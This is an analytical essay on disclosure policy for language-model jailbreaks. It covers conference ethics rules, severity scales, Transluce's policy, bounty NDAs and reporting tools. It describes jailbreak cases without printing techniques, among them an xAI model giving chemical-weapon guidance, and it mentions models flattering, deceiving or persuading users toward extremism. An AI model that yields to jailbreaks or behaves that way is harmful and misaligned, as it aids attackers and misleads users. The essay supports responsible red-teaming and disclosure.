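The USENIX Security Symposium, a leading conference in the field, has made ethical analysis a condition of publication. In its 2027 call for papers, USENIX tells reviewers to evaluate the ethics of the research and of its implications, and allows the organisers to reject a paper on ethical grounds. Since 2026, submissions have needed a stakeholder-based ethics analysis, in which authors work out who their research could affect and how. Accepted papers can use another approach if their authors justify it. Under the 2025 guidelines, authors had to consider ethics thoroughly but did not have to follow the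 document exactly.

Other security conferences are also paying more attention to ethics. IEEE Security and Privacy introduced a research ethics committee in 2022, and Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity research is getting new ethics rules* reports that both it and ACM CCS have emphasised ethical review in recent calls for papers. For 2026, ACM CCS adopted the USENIX ethics policy as its detailed guidance. It gives the ethics section space outside the page limit, so authors don't have to cut results to make room for it.

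ACM CCS also warns authors that approval from a university ethics board is neither strictly necessary nor always sufficient. The warning is relevant to jailbreak research because these boards mainly protect human participants, and tests of language models usually have none. Owiredu-Ashley concluded that he did not need board approval, and Wang and colleagues' university told them that they did not need it either. A conference reviewer may therefore be the first person outside the team with a duty to ask whether publication is wise.

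The same conferences can also reject papers for withholding too much. USENIX's *Ethics and open science policy* requires authors to share their data, scripts and code publicly and permanently. USENIX can immediately reject a paper that doesn't comply, even one that reviewers have conditionally accepted. Under its *Submission instructions* for 2026, authors who believe they can't share some material must justify an exception when they submit. If the reviewers aren't persuaded, the authors must share the material or have the paper rejected.

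A red-teamer can go wrong by releasing dangerous material or by failing to convince reviewers that the material is dangerous. She has to make her case at submission, when a developer may still be working on a fix and nobody knows how long the danger will last. If she expects sceptical reviewers, she may release more than she thinks wise, out of the same fear of a penalty that drives self-censorship.

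Wang and colleagues' paper may reflect pressure to look both open and cautious. They say they share their materials in line with ACM CCS's open science policy, and they describe the placeholders and encrypted answers as a balance between openness and safety. Perhaps they would have released the same things anyway. But a rule that rewards visible sharing and visible caution gives researchers a reason to publish a repository with something conspicuously removed, whether or not the removal protects anyone.

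Conferences have limited power over any of this. They can refuse to endorse a paper, but its authors can still post it online.

### Silence for other reasons

Honest testers, like criminals, can have a reason to keep the jailbreaks they find private. A jailbreak that still works saves effort on the next job, and reporting it may get it patched.

Benchmark makers need secrecy for a related reason. If MLCommons published its prompts, developers could train their models to refuse those prompts and earn better grades without making the models safer. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* cites research finding that most public benchmarks have almost no useful life. JailbreakBench's makers accept that risk because they put more weight on reproducibility, and they require people who submit attacks to make them public. Both positions are reasonable, since secrecy keeps a test accurate for longer but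 makes it harder for outsiders to find its mistakes.

Commercial interests can favour either secrecy or publicity. Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, says in its *Disclosures* that the techniques and vulnerabilities it discovers feed its "proprietary knowledge base" and strengthen its product. It has a reason to keep its best techniques secret, since competitors could copy them, but also a reason to advertise its successes. On the same page, it counts 156 vulnerabilities reported to companies, with 132 accepted and 98 fixed. These include flaws in ordinary software, so the counts are weak evidence of how often developers fix jailbreaks.

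Money also explains why some findings never exist. Owiredu-Ashley had planned 6,000 conversations and ran 15 because he couldn't afford the rest.

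## Which findings are serious enough to delay or restrict?

Owiredu-Ashley, Wang and colleagues, and MLCommons each decided how dangerous their own material was, and they withheld different parts of it. A shared severity scale would at least let researchers compare their findings. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that when nobody will ever fully solve a security problem, people need a standard way to describe severity so they know what to deal with first.

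Developers now mostly grade the severity of findings themselves. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that outsiders often can't see the criteria, and that a finding one company rates as most serious may be considered minor by another. Companies also like to advertise that their models have withstood outside testing, which gives them a reason to rate a successful jailbreak as less serious than it is.

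### Anthropic's severity scale

In July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) framework, written with industry partners after US export controls led it to suspend its model Claude Fable 5. It covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Graders score each jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available, including other companies' models.
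- **Breadth:** how many distinct targets or types of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill someone who already knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

Adding the scores gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* that a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safeguards for many offensive tasks is CJS-4, for example, while getting a model to reproduce a web attack from common tutorials is CJS-0.

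If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0, however broad or easy to use the jailbreak is. Otherwise, graders may raise the calculated level, for instance because the model found a serious unknown flaw in widely used software or because no fix is likely soon, but they may not lower it.

The floor stops a developer from arguing the total down after adding up the scores, but the developer can still choose low scores, and a zero for capability gain is enough to dismiss the whole finding. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest a better safeguard for when developers grade their own submissions. An independent expert would hear appeals, company leaders would have to sign off on any decision to overrule the expert, and the company would publish how often that happened.

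### The same output at two different times

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw disclosed in December 2021 in widely used logging software. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and used it to find the flaw when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have rated as severe because it gave an attacker something valuable. A jailbreak that produces the same result today rates CJS-0, because every scanner detects the flaw and the attacker gains nothing.

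This is a sensible way to measure what a jailbreak adds, but it doesn't measure the overall danger. A software flaw can be most dangerous just after it becomes public, yet a jailbreak that only repeats the public information would score zero then.

Restrictions on publication should expire because the baseline of existing tools keeps moving. A researcher who withholds a model's output because it goes beyond those tools should reconsider when the tools improve, since withholding it may no longer protect anyone after a few months.

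The rule can penalize careful testers, though. A red-teamer who wants to show that a jailbreak works without creating anything dangerous would ask the model for something old and harmless, such as Log4Shell. That demonstration has no capability gain, so a grader who looks only at what she submitted would give it a zero, even if the same technique could uncover unknown flaws. To get a serious score, she would have to produce a more dangerous result. A conscientious grader would avoid this by trying the technique on harder tasks before giving it a zero.

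The baseline also depends on how careful other companies are. If a rival's model is just as capable but has weak safeguards, attackers can use it instead, so a jailbreak of the better-protected model adds little to what they can do. Each company could then cite the others' weak safeguards to rate its own jailbreaks as minor. Shevlane and Dafoe warned authors against a similar excuse, that somebody else will publish anyway.

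Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) makes a comparison of this kind in discussing the Amazon report behind the suspension. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the single exploit demonstration. On those facts, the Amazon report would score at or near zero. That may well be right, but Anthropic ran the tests and drafted the scale, and the suspended model was its own.

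### Does publishing make a jailbreak more severe?

Under Anthropic's draft, a jailbreak gets the full discoverability score if it is already public or so easy to find that it is effectively public. It gets zero if finding it takes months of specialist work "and/or" a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. A researcher can therefore raise the severity of her own finding by publishing the technique.

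Once a software flaw is public, a jailbreak that finds it no longer provides a capability gain, but publishing the jailbreak itself makes it more discoverable. A researcher who has used a jailbreak to find a flaw could therefore report the flaw to the vendor, let it become public after the patch, and keep the jailbreak private.

Counting publicity makes sense for a developer deciding what to fix first, because a technique that thousands of people have seen needs attention before one that a single careful person knows about. But under the draft, a trusted reporter's silence also counts as evidence that attackers can't get the technique. If she found it in an afternoon, it qualifies for both the full score, because it is easy to find, and zero, because she is keeping it confidential. The draft doesn't resolve this conflict. The full score seems right, because her silence doesn't stop someone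 else from finding the technique just as quickly.

The developer also has to decide who counts as "trusted". An unknown student and a well-known laboratory could get different scores even if they would keep a secret equally well.

Scoring a jailbreak lower because it is confidential might even encourage publication. If developers fix high-scoring jailbreaks first, those reported privately wait longer, and a researcher can raise the priority of hers by posting the technique online. In the earlier worked example, private reporting was the best choice only if the developer was likely to act, and a scale that makes private reports look less urgent makes action less likely.

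Whether the rule favours secrecy depends on what the researcher wants to publish. Discoverability concerns the technique, and a paper can report that a model's safeguards fail against cyberattack requests, and how badly, without making the technique much easier to obtain. Other people might then look for a jailbreak, but they would still have to find one. The score therefore supports withholding the instructions for the jailbreak, but it gives a developer no good reason to object to a report that the safeguards fail. A developer that cited a higher score to block such a report would be using the scale to encourage self-censorship.

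Other scoring systems handle publicity differently. 0DIN's *Quantifying the Unruly* presents an earlier scale for jailbreaks whose formula leaves out discoverability, so publication doesn't change the score. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use for software flaws, has a base score for the harm a flaw could do and a separate adjustment for whether attackers have working exploit code. Separating those judgements seems better for researchers, because they can see how harmful a finding is before they consider what publishing it would change.

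### The Frontier Model Forum's version

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has released its own framework for cyber jailbreaks. Kumari described version 1.0 in *Explained* in November 2026 and reported that the Forum would take comments until 21 December. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the Forum advises against relying on the framework in the meantime.

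The Forum uses nearly the same four factors but groups them into severity (capability gain and scope) and likelihood (ease of deployment and ease of discovery).

| | Anthropic's draft | Frontier Model Forum, version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Levels CJS-0 to CJS-4 | Rating from low to critical, based on four scores of 0 to 3 |
| Top score for capability gain | Expert-level output, or major help to experts | Roughly what the model could do without safeguards |
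| Zero capability gain | Scoring stops and the finding is informational | No better than existing tools, so ordinary policies and security ratings apply |
| Lowest score for discovery | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter's silence | Heavy computing costs, privileged access or specialised infrastructure |
| Top score for discovery | Public, or very easy to find | Anyone can look it up and use it |

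The change to the lowest discovery score is an improvement. As Tom's Hardware describes it, a technique now scores zero because finding it takes substantial resources. A researcher's silence doesn't affect how much it takes, so an easily found technique would no longer look safe just because she kept it to herself.

Publishing a finding still raises its total score. An invented jailbreak might score 3 for capability gain, 2 for scope, 2 for ease of deployment and 0 for ease of discovery, for a total of 7 out of 12. If the researcher publishes the full technique, ease of discovery rises to 3 and the total to 10. The severity half (capability gain and scope) stays at 5, while the likelihood half (ease of deployment and discovery) rises from 2 to 5. If she also released a program that let a novice run the attack, ease of deployment would rise to 3 and the total to 11. Readers who see both halves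 can tell how much of the rating comes from the finding and how much from the way she released it.

Tom's Hardware also reports that capability gain acts as both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores. If this means that a small gain caps the final rating, publishing a technique that gives attackers little can't make it a critical finding. In Anthropic's draft, publicity adds the same amount to the score for any gain above zero.

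The resemblance between the frameworks is weak evidence that either is right. Tom's Hardware calls them "strikingly similar" and notes that Anthropic helped found the Forum, though it couldn't confirm that the company worked on the new document. Both come from the companies whose models the researchers are testing, and neither includes what the public gains from learning about a jailbreak. Both leave out biological and chemical weapons, where a wrong decision to publish could do the most damage.

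### Would waiting help?

Researchers can't tell from a severity rating whether delaying publication would achieve anything. Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, gives that question more weight than severity. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated August 2026, divides findings into security vulnerabilities and behavioural flaws.

To count as a security vulnerability, a flaw must be reproducible and meet three conditions: people widely agree that it is undesirable, malicious users could exploit it to cause concrete harm in the near term, and a specific, feasible technical fix exists. Transluce generally reports such vulnerabilities to the developer first. For publicly available systems, it then waits no more than 60 days before publishing, unless both sides agree to extend the deadline and the developer is making a real effort to fix the problem.

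Most of Transluce's findings are behavioural flaws, such as flattery, deception, manipulation and harmful responses to people in distress. For these, it decides case by case whether to notify the developer before publishing. It considers whether a fix is feasible, whether the developer is likely to make it during the delay, and whether the public is safer with the flaw secret or known. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice to people with eating disorders, telling the public at once could help families avoid it, and there is little for an attacker to steal.

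Some findings are hard to categorize. Suppose Transluce finds a universal jailbreak that gets a model with public weights to help with biological weapons. Transluce names universal jailbreaks as an example of a security vulnerability, but nobody can fix the copies people have already downloaded, so this one seems to fail the third condition. On a strict reading, a very dangerous finding would lose its presumption of advance notice and fall into the same category as flattery. The lack of a fix would also count against waiting.

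Transluce avoids that result with an exception. It may withhold information that would foreseeably do more harm than good, especially for open-weight models or other systems that nobody can feasibly patch. It could therefore announce that the safeguards fail without publishing the technique. It should probably still tell the developer and the companies that host the model, since the developer can strengthen its next release and hosts can add their own screening.

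For hosted models, the case for a 60-day embargo weakens if Google's pessimism about fixes is right for a particular jailbreak, because there may be no specific fix to wait for. A developer that wants researchers to wait has to be willing to say that it can fix the problem.

Anthropic's draft rates a jailbreak as more severe if it has no near-term fix, while Transluce considers the lack of a fix a reason not to delay publication. These positions are compatible, because a technique that nobody can fix is more dangerous and an embargo doesn't change that. The researcher therefore has to decide whether to publish the technique at all.

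FAR.AI's finding that several models would try to persuade people of extremist views is harder to classify. Transluce generally treats extremism as a behavioural flaw, but this finding might qualify as a security vulnerability because a recruiter could exploit the flaw and the large improvements in newer models suggest that developers could fix it. Immediate publication would warn parents and schools but also show recruiters which model to use. Intuitive judgement is hard to avoid in a case like this, and Transluce's policy openly allows it.

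Even "universal" has no settled meaning. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a think tank, calls a jailbreak universal if the same added text works on many different requests, even in unrelated subjects. A jailbreak that works for every kind of cyberattack and nothing else would meet FAR.AI's definition but might not meet CNAS's. Anthropic and the Forum score breadth on a scale, which avoids the need for a cutoff.

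### Giving the details only to vetted people

When a finding is too dangerous to publish in full but too useful to withhold entirely, researchers can use tiered access, which lets everyone read the conclusions but only approved people see the sensitive details. The best-known recent example comes from biology.

Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether a customer is asking for something dangerous. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in *Science* in October 2025, Wittmann and colleagues tested whether AI could redesign harmful proteins so that this software would miss them. The team, led by Microsoft researchers, worked entirely on computers, without making any of the proteins, and found that the software didn't reliably detect the redesigned versions. They then worked in confidence with the software's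 makers to update it, and the updated versions caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work.

The researchers published the weakness, their general approach and the improvement. They withheld sensitive data and some of the code, because these could help someone get a dangerous order past the checks. An embargo wouldn't have solved the problem, since the updated software still missed some designs and not every DNA supplier had to install it.

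The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit based in Geneva, controls access to the withheld material. Applicants must give their identity, affiliation and intended use, and biosecurity experts review each request. Successful applicants sign agreements with confidentiality terms. The material is divided by hazard, so a person who needs a summary doesn't also receive the software. IBBIS can release items more widely if the danger subsides, and the arrangement provides for another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes.

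*ADVERSA* offers prompts on request, which is a simpler form of tiered access. This requires almost no resources, but it relies on one person to judge strangers' motives and keep answering email. A separate institution can apply the same criteria to everyone and outlast the project. IBBIS wasn't a complete outsider, since one of the paper's authors worked there.

Tiered access suited this case because the defenders were a fairly small group that IBBIS could identify. It makes less sense for an ordinary jailbreak of a hosted model, because the researcher can publish the details after a fix. It could work well for jailbreaks of open-weight models, or for evidence that a model gives real help with weapons. In both cases, other researchers need to check the result, and no patch will make the details harmless.

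Independent researchers are the most likely to lose out. Many jailbreakers have no university or company affiliation, so a form that asks for one puts them at a disadvantage even if their purpose is legitimate. Confidentiality terms can also make criticism harder, because a researcher who finds a mistake in the restricted data may not be allowed to show readers the evidence.

Giving more people access to the material improves scrutiny but makes a leak more likely. If each approved person had a 1% chance of leaking it in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%, with 10 people and about 40% with 50. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why IBBIS divides the material by hazard, which lets it admit many people to the safer parts while keeping the group that sees the most dangerous parts small.

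## Can a researcher report a jailbreak and still publish it?

A researcher who gets Claude Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks can report the jailbreak to Anthropic and later publish it. If her jailbreak gets help with biological weapons and she submits it to Anthropic's bounty program, she needs the company's consent to publish, even after it has fixed the problem. If the model comes from Google, Meta or xAI, she may struggle to find anyone who will handle her report.

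### What each company accepts

Barton-Cooper and Gleave compared the developers' channels in August 2026 and found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks.

OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty, announced in March 2026, pays for problems such as attacks that hijack a user's AI agent. It excludes jailbreaks, though OpenAI may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to harm and has a specific remedy. OpenAI's private Bio Bounty, made permanent in July, pays $50,000 for a universal jailbreak that defeats a predefined biosafety challenge. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) if accepted.

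Anthropic also has two programmes. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* is for universal jailbreaks that get past the classifiers on its deployed models. The newer cyber programme covers only Fable 5 and pays nothing, but anyone can use it without signing an NDA.

| Channel | Jailbreaks accepted | Who may submit | What the researcher must keep confidential | Does secrecy end after a fix? | May she tell other developers? |
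|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Bio Bounty | Universal, for biological risks, in GPT-5.6 | Accepted applicants | Prompts, answers, findings and communications | No end stated | Unclear |
| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty | None, with case-by-case exceptions | The public | Not stated in the announcement | Not stated | Not stated |
| Anthropic, Model Safety Bug Bounty | Universal | Accepted applicants | All jailbreaks, unless Anthropic consents | No | Unclear |
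| Anthropic, cyber programme | Cyber, in Claude Fable 5 | Anyone | The finding, until a date coordinated with Anthropic | Yes, on the coordinated date | Yes |
| Google, feedback inside its products | Individual answers only | Any user | No agreement mentioned | Not applicable | No restriction mentioned |
| Meta | None in its bounty | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
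| xAI, safety email address | Any "model issues" | Anyone | No agreement mentioned | Not applicable | No restriction mentioned |

The entries for Google, Meta and xAI and the terms of Anthropic's two programmes come from Barton-Cooper and Gleave's account. OpenAI's secrecy clause comes from the company's own April 2026 terms, *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, which put "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications" under the NDA.

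Google's channel has no confidentiality agreement, but it isn't much use for reporting a jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried it. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, or fill in a legal form explaining why the answer is unlawful in her country. Google doesn't acknowledge the thumbs-down, and it warns that the legal form may lead to no action. Neither option lets a researcher explain the method that produced the answer, which Google would need to know to block the jailbreak rather than a single answer.

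*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting flaws in AI, including forms run by developers, security agencies and incident databases. Nine allow public disclosure, among them forms at Google and OpenAI, but that count can overstate how free researchers are to publish jailbreaks. Google sends problems with a model's content elsewhere, and a 2024 copy of OpenAI's page on Bugcrowd, a bounty platform, lists jailbreaks as out of scope. Both companies are most willing to let people publish ordinary security flaws.

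A researcher's reporting options also depend on the type of harm the jailbreak enables. Anthropic's cyber programme is for jailbreaks that get past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, which Anthropic says don't cover fraud without malware. So a researcher who gets the model to write convincing scam messages probably can't use this programme, the most open jailbreak channel at any of the five companies.

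### How long does the secrecy last?

A researcher under an embargo may publish after a known date or once the developer releases a fix, but an indefinite NDA has no such end. Anthropic's bounty terms, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote them, forbid disclosure of "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones)" without the company's express consent.

An indefinite NDA also removes the deadline that gives the company a reason to fix the problem quickly, and it lets the company delay without anyone outside finding out.

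Anthropic itself uses embargoes when it reports flaws in other people's software. It generally publishes the full technical details 30 days after the vendor releases a patch, so that users have time to install it. In a public bounty policy covering its own services, Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to disclose vulnerabilities and asks them to coordinate the timing. The company could defend treating jailbreaks differently, because a software patch usually removes a flaw completely, while a classifier may block only some versions of a jailbreak. That would be a good reason to keep the prompts secret for longer, but a poor reason to stop a researcher from saying that she found a jailbreak.

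Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that bounties with NDAs are eroding a compromise that security researchers and software vendors took years to reach. They quote Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty and asks why anyone would accept such terms "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". One reason to accept them is a $50,000 bounty. Another is that a researcher who wants the developer to fix a biological jailbreak may have no other formal way to reach the right team.

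It is hard to say whether a researcher who signs a confidentiality agreement and then stays silent is censoring herself. She is if she thinks the public should know and only the prospect of a lawsuit stops her. But she may also stay silent because she promised to in exchange for money and access, and would keep the promise even if nobody could enforce it. In both cases, readers don't learn what she found.

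### When the jailbreak works on several companies' models

A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on another's. An agreement with the first company may then prevent the researcher from warning the second. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think neither OpenAI's NDA nor Anthropic's clearly permits such a warning. A careful researcher would probably assume it is forbidden, since she would have to defend any lawsuit.

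Extending the earlier example shows how much misuse this allows. Suppose a jailbreak works on three companies' models, and attackers misuse each model once a day. Each company fixes the problem 30 days after a private report or seven days after full publication. Once the jailbreak is published, attackers misuse each unfixed model 10 times a day. The researcher reports to one company on day 0.

| What she does about the other two companies | Misuses of the first model in a year | Misuses of the other two | Total |
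|---|---|---|---|
| Tells them on day 0 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| Tells them privately on day 45 | 30 | 150 | 180 |
| Publishes everything on day 45 | 30 | 230 | 260 |
| Never tells them | 30 | 730 | 760 |

In this example, an embargo that ends on day 45 is far better than permanent silence, even if she then publishes recklessly. But letting her warn the other companies at once would help more than letting her publish later. That advantage shrinks if the other companies find the jailbreak themselves or ignore her warning.

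The first company could also pass the report on to other developers. The Frontier Model Forum has brokered an agreement that lets its members, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, share such information. Outsiders can't see how much the members use the agreement, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want them to disclose this. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the same flaw could plausibly affect both. A company has a commercial reason not to share, because a weakness in a rival's model may help its own sales.

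Researchers without an NDA can report a jailbreak to every affected organisation, but doing so is laborious. In a vulnerability disclosure policy, Anthropic asks people who find a flaw in several AI services to report it separately to each organisation. The forms in Longpre and colleagues' survey have between seven and 53 fields and use different categories for the same problem. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. Many people post their jailbreaks on social media instead.

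### The report that xAI didn't answer

In October 2025 Barton-Cooper found a universal jailbreak of xAI's model. The company, now called SpaceXAI, excludes model issues from its bounty and directs people to an email address instead. He emailed screenshots of several very harmful answers, including redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

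This is one email from one researcher, and the company may have read it and fixed the problem without telling him. Even so, silence is a bad outcome for a report about chemical weapons, because he couldn't tell whether publishing would expose a weakness that hadn't been fixed.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may contribute to such silence, since a record that a company knew of a danger could later help someone show that it was negligent. They note that in April 2026 OpenAI testified for a bill limiting developers' liability for mass harm, a position it later abandoned. The testimony shows that OpenAI was worried about liability, but it doesn't explain what happened at another company. Ignoring a report also doesn't prevent a record, because the researcher still has his email and the automatic reply.

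Better connections help only somewhat. Gleave says developers listen to FAR.AI's reports but dispute how serious the findings are, set their own timetable for fixes and don't guarantee they will act. The two men have sometimes had to contact individual employees to get attention for a finding. A student who knows nobody at the company can't do that.

Both authors work in the field they want to reform. Barton-Cooper finds jailbreaks, so he would benefit from public credit and year-round bounties. FAR.AI could win work as an independent grader if developers had to use one. But FAR.AI also tests models for OpenAI, which gives Gleave a reason to be polite about OpenAI in public. Readers can easily verify their complaint about OpenAI's NDA from the company's terms, but have to rely on Barton-Cooper's word for their account of the xAI report.

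### Why developers want confidentiality

Developers have good reasons for some of this secrecy. Until a company blocks a jailbreak, anyone who sees the prompt can use it, and a detailed answer about a biological weapon remains dangerous after the fix. OpenAI's April challenge used five fixed questions, so a participant who published them could have spoiled the test for everyone else.

Some bounties also cover unreleased systems. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* invited researchers to attack classifiers that the company had not yet deployed. Asking for silence about an unreleased product is reasonable, since nobody is relying on it and the company may still change it.

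Outsiders can also misjudge how serious a jailbreak is. A skilled jailbreaker with no training in chemistry can't easily tell whether a model's instructions for making a poison would work, because a confident wrong answer looks much like a right one. The developer can ask a chemist to check them. Companies that dispute the severity of FAR.AI's findings may sometimes be right, though, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe, they also have an incentive to play down failures.

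The number of reports is another problem. At a July forum held by the CVE Program (2026), which assigns standard identification numbers to software flaws, participants said AI tools had increased both the volume of reports and the work of checking them. The problem is probably worse for jailbreaks, because anyone with a chatbot account can produce something that looks like one. OpenAI rules out jailbreaks that only make a model use rude language or repeat what a search engine would find. A company that accepted every report would need staff to read a great many of these to find a serious one, such as a report about chemical weapons.

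These arguments justify keeping prompts and dangerous answers confidential and filtering reports, but they don't justify forbidding a researcher to say, a year after a fix, that a safeguard once failed. Strict terms may also deter some people from submitting reports that developers want. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite largely critical comments on the forum Hacker News about OpenAI's bounty, including one from a user who worked on similar problems but thought signing an NDA was "a lot to ask". Forum comments are weak evidence of how many capable people stay away, but nothing in OpenAI's terms would attract someone who mainly wants to publish.

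### Narrower agreements and clearer grading

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that NDAs should cover only full prompts and harmful answers. The researcher could describe her work in general terms after a fix, or after a reasonable period without one. She could also tell governments and any other developer whose models the jailbreak affects. This would keep the most dangerous material confidential and restore the deadline for a fix.

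Deciding what counts as general terms is difficult. "I found a universal jailbreak and OpenAI fixed it in 40 days" gives an attacker almost nothing. But other researchers would want to know what kind of method it was, and FAR.AI's test suggests that an expert can do a lot with a good description. If the company decides how much detail is acceptable, it can still delay a paper by objecting to each draft. An agreement could avoid most of these disputes by listing in advance what the researcher may always publish, such as the model's name, the type of harm, the dates of the report and fix, and whether the jailbreak was universal.

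The second period in the proposal, which lets her publish even without a fix, matters because some jailbreaks may never have one. OpenAI explained on its 2024 Bugcrowd page that model safety problems are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". If that is true of a particular jailbreak, an agreement that lasts until the fix would prevent her from ever publishing it.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want developers to publish the criteria by which they grade jailbreaks, in enough detail for an expert to apply them. Anthropic's draft severity scale does this for cyberattacks. Doing the same for biology would be harder, because a precise list of the most dangerous answers might guide someone who wanted to cause harm. A developer could publish general criteria and show the details only to vetted experts.

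An appeal to an independent expert would help a researcher who thinks the company has rated her finding too low, but it wouldn't let her publish if the agreement covers everything she submitted. Some Hacker News users complained that people who sign OpenAI's NDA have no recourse if the company rejects their submission, so they could end up with neither the reward nor the right to speak. A simple rule would release a researcher from confidentiality whenever the developer rejects her finding as minor. The company loses little by this if it believes the finding is harmless, and any objection it has to publication is a reason to reconsider the rating.

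### Could a clearinghouse handle reports?

For the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse that would receive jailbreak reports all year, check who is submitting them, and grade the reports by one standard. It would tell every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo. It would then help the researcher publish with credit, pay her from a fund that the developers contribute to, and report how long each company took to fix its models.

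Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, proposed adapting the disclosure process for software flaws to the wider range of problems in machine learning. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) then described a central body that would send each report to everyone who could help fix the flaw, including data providers, app makers and the sites that host models, and release it to the public after a delay. It argued for a central body because flaws that transfer between models are riskier to reveal before every company has fixed them, and because outsiders often don't know which products contain a given model.

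A clearinghouse would solve the problem in the example above, because a single report would reach all three companies on day 0. It would also free the researcher from bargaining with a company that controls her account and, in some cases, her reward.

A clearinghouse would create new difficulties, though. Its store of unfixed jailbreaks would be an attractive target for thieves, as Longpre and colleagues warn about any central collection of flaws. Companies would also work at different speeds. If two fix a jailbreak in a week and a third needs three months, the clearinghouse has to choose between exposing the third company's users and keeping everyone else waiting. CERT/CC settles this for software with a fixed deadline, but that wouldn't suit open-weight models.

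Money from developers could weaken a clearinghouse's independence, particularly if the largest contributors also received the worst grades. The clearinghouse could publish that a company had ignored a report, but it couldn't make the company fix anything unless a law or contract gave it that authority. Publicity alone may still be useful, because it would give researchers a record of each company's fixes, which they now lack.

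### How far do developers use FLARE-AI?

FLARE-AI, a free reporting tool that Longpre, Zhu and colleagues released in July 2026, is the nearest thing to a clearinghouse. It accepts reports of any flaw in any general-purpose AI system. The person reporting first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. FLARE-AI does not accept such material, because possessing it can be a crime even for a researcher, and directs anyone reporting it to the appropriate authorities. Everyone else fills in at least six fields, and up to 30 to give more detail.

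FLARE-AI turns the answers into a report in a standard, machine-readable format. It suggests which developers, agencies and databases should receive the report, and the researcher chooses among them. She can also download it and send it herself. FLARE-AI doesn't store reports centrally by default, which reduces the risk of theft but means it doesn't track whether anyone fixed the flaw.

That work falls to the organisations that receive the reports, above all CERT/CC. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that reports can go into VINCE, the system CERT/CC uses to coordinate software disclosures. Specialists there review each report and, if they think it warrants action, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also give the flaw a standard identification number and publish a notice so that businesses using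 the model learn of it. For a jailbreak that transfers between models, this is much closer to what Barton-Cooper and Gleave want than a single company's reporting form.

Developers helped design the tool, but there is little sign yet that they use it. The team consulted nine people from seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, but nobody from xAI. Longpre and colleagues say several organisations have committed to connecting their systems. But at the launch, Zhu and colleagues described the tool as a demo that delivered reports only to "a few organizations", and didn't say whether any of these was a developer. Security researchers tried early versions by filing reports about flaws they had already found. These trials improved the form but couldn't show whether companies respond. Longpre and colleagues leave the effect on reporting and coordination to future research.

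El Destape's *La herramienta que las tecnológicas no quieren que conozcas* reports experts' warnings that if FLARE-AI is used more widely, it will have to filter out irrelevant reports and get support from bodies with enough authority to confirm the real ones. It also mentions a US bill that would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write reporting standards and keep a central database. The institute's involvement could supply some of that authority.

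FLARE-AI is most useful to a researcher who hasn't signed a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). She can send a jailbreak to several companies and CERT/CC at once, tell them when she plans to publish, and keep the final decision about publication. A participant in OpenAI's Bio Bounty who did the same with a finding from the programme could breach her NDA just by sending the report.

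## Do account bans and legal threats deter red-teaming?

Even a researcher who never signs a non-disclosure agreement accepts a contract with the developer when she opens an account. The terms of service usually include a usage policy that forbids certain requests, and safety tests often require making those requests. For example, to learn whether a model will help someone build a bomb, she has to ask it for that help. The terms can also restrict her methods. Stanford CRFM points out that a developer could read a ban on "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection" broadly enough to cover the search for flaws.

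A developer that objects to a researcher's red-teaming can suspend her account, withdraw any special access it has given her, or sue. Suspension is the easiest because it doesn't require going to court and costs the company almost nothing. It can also end her other projects that use the same model.

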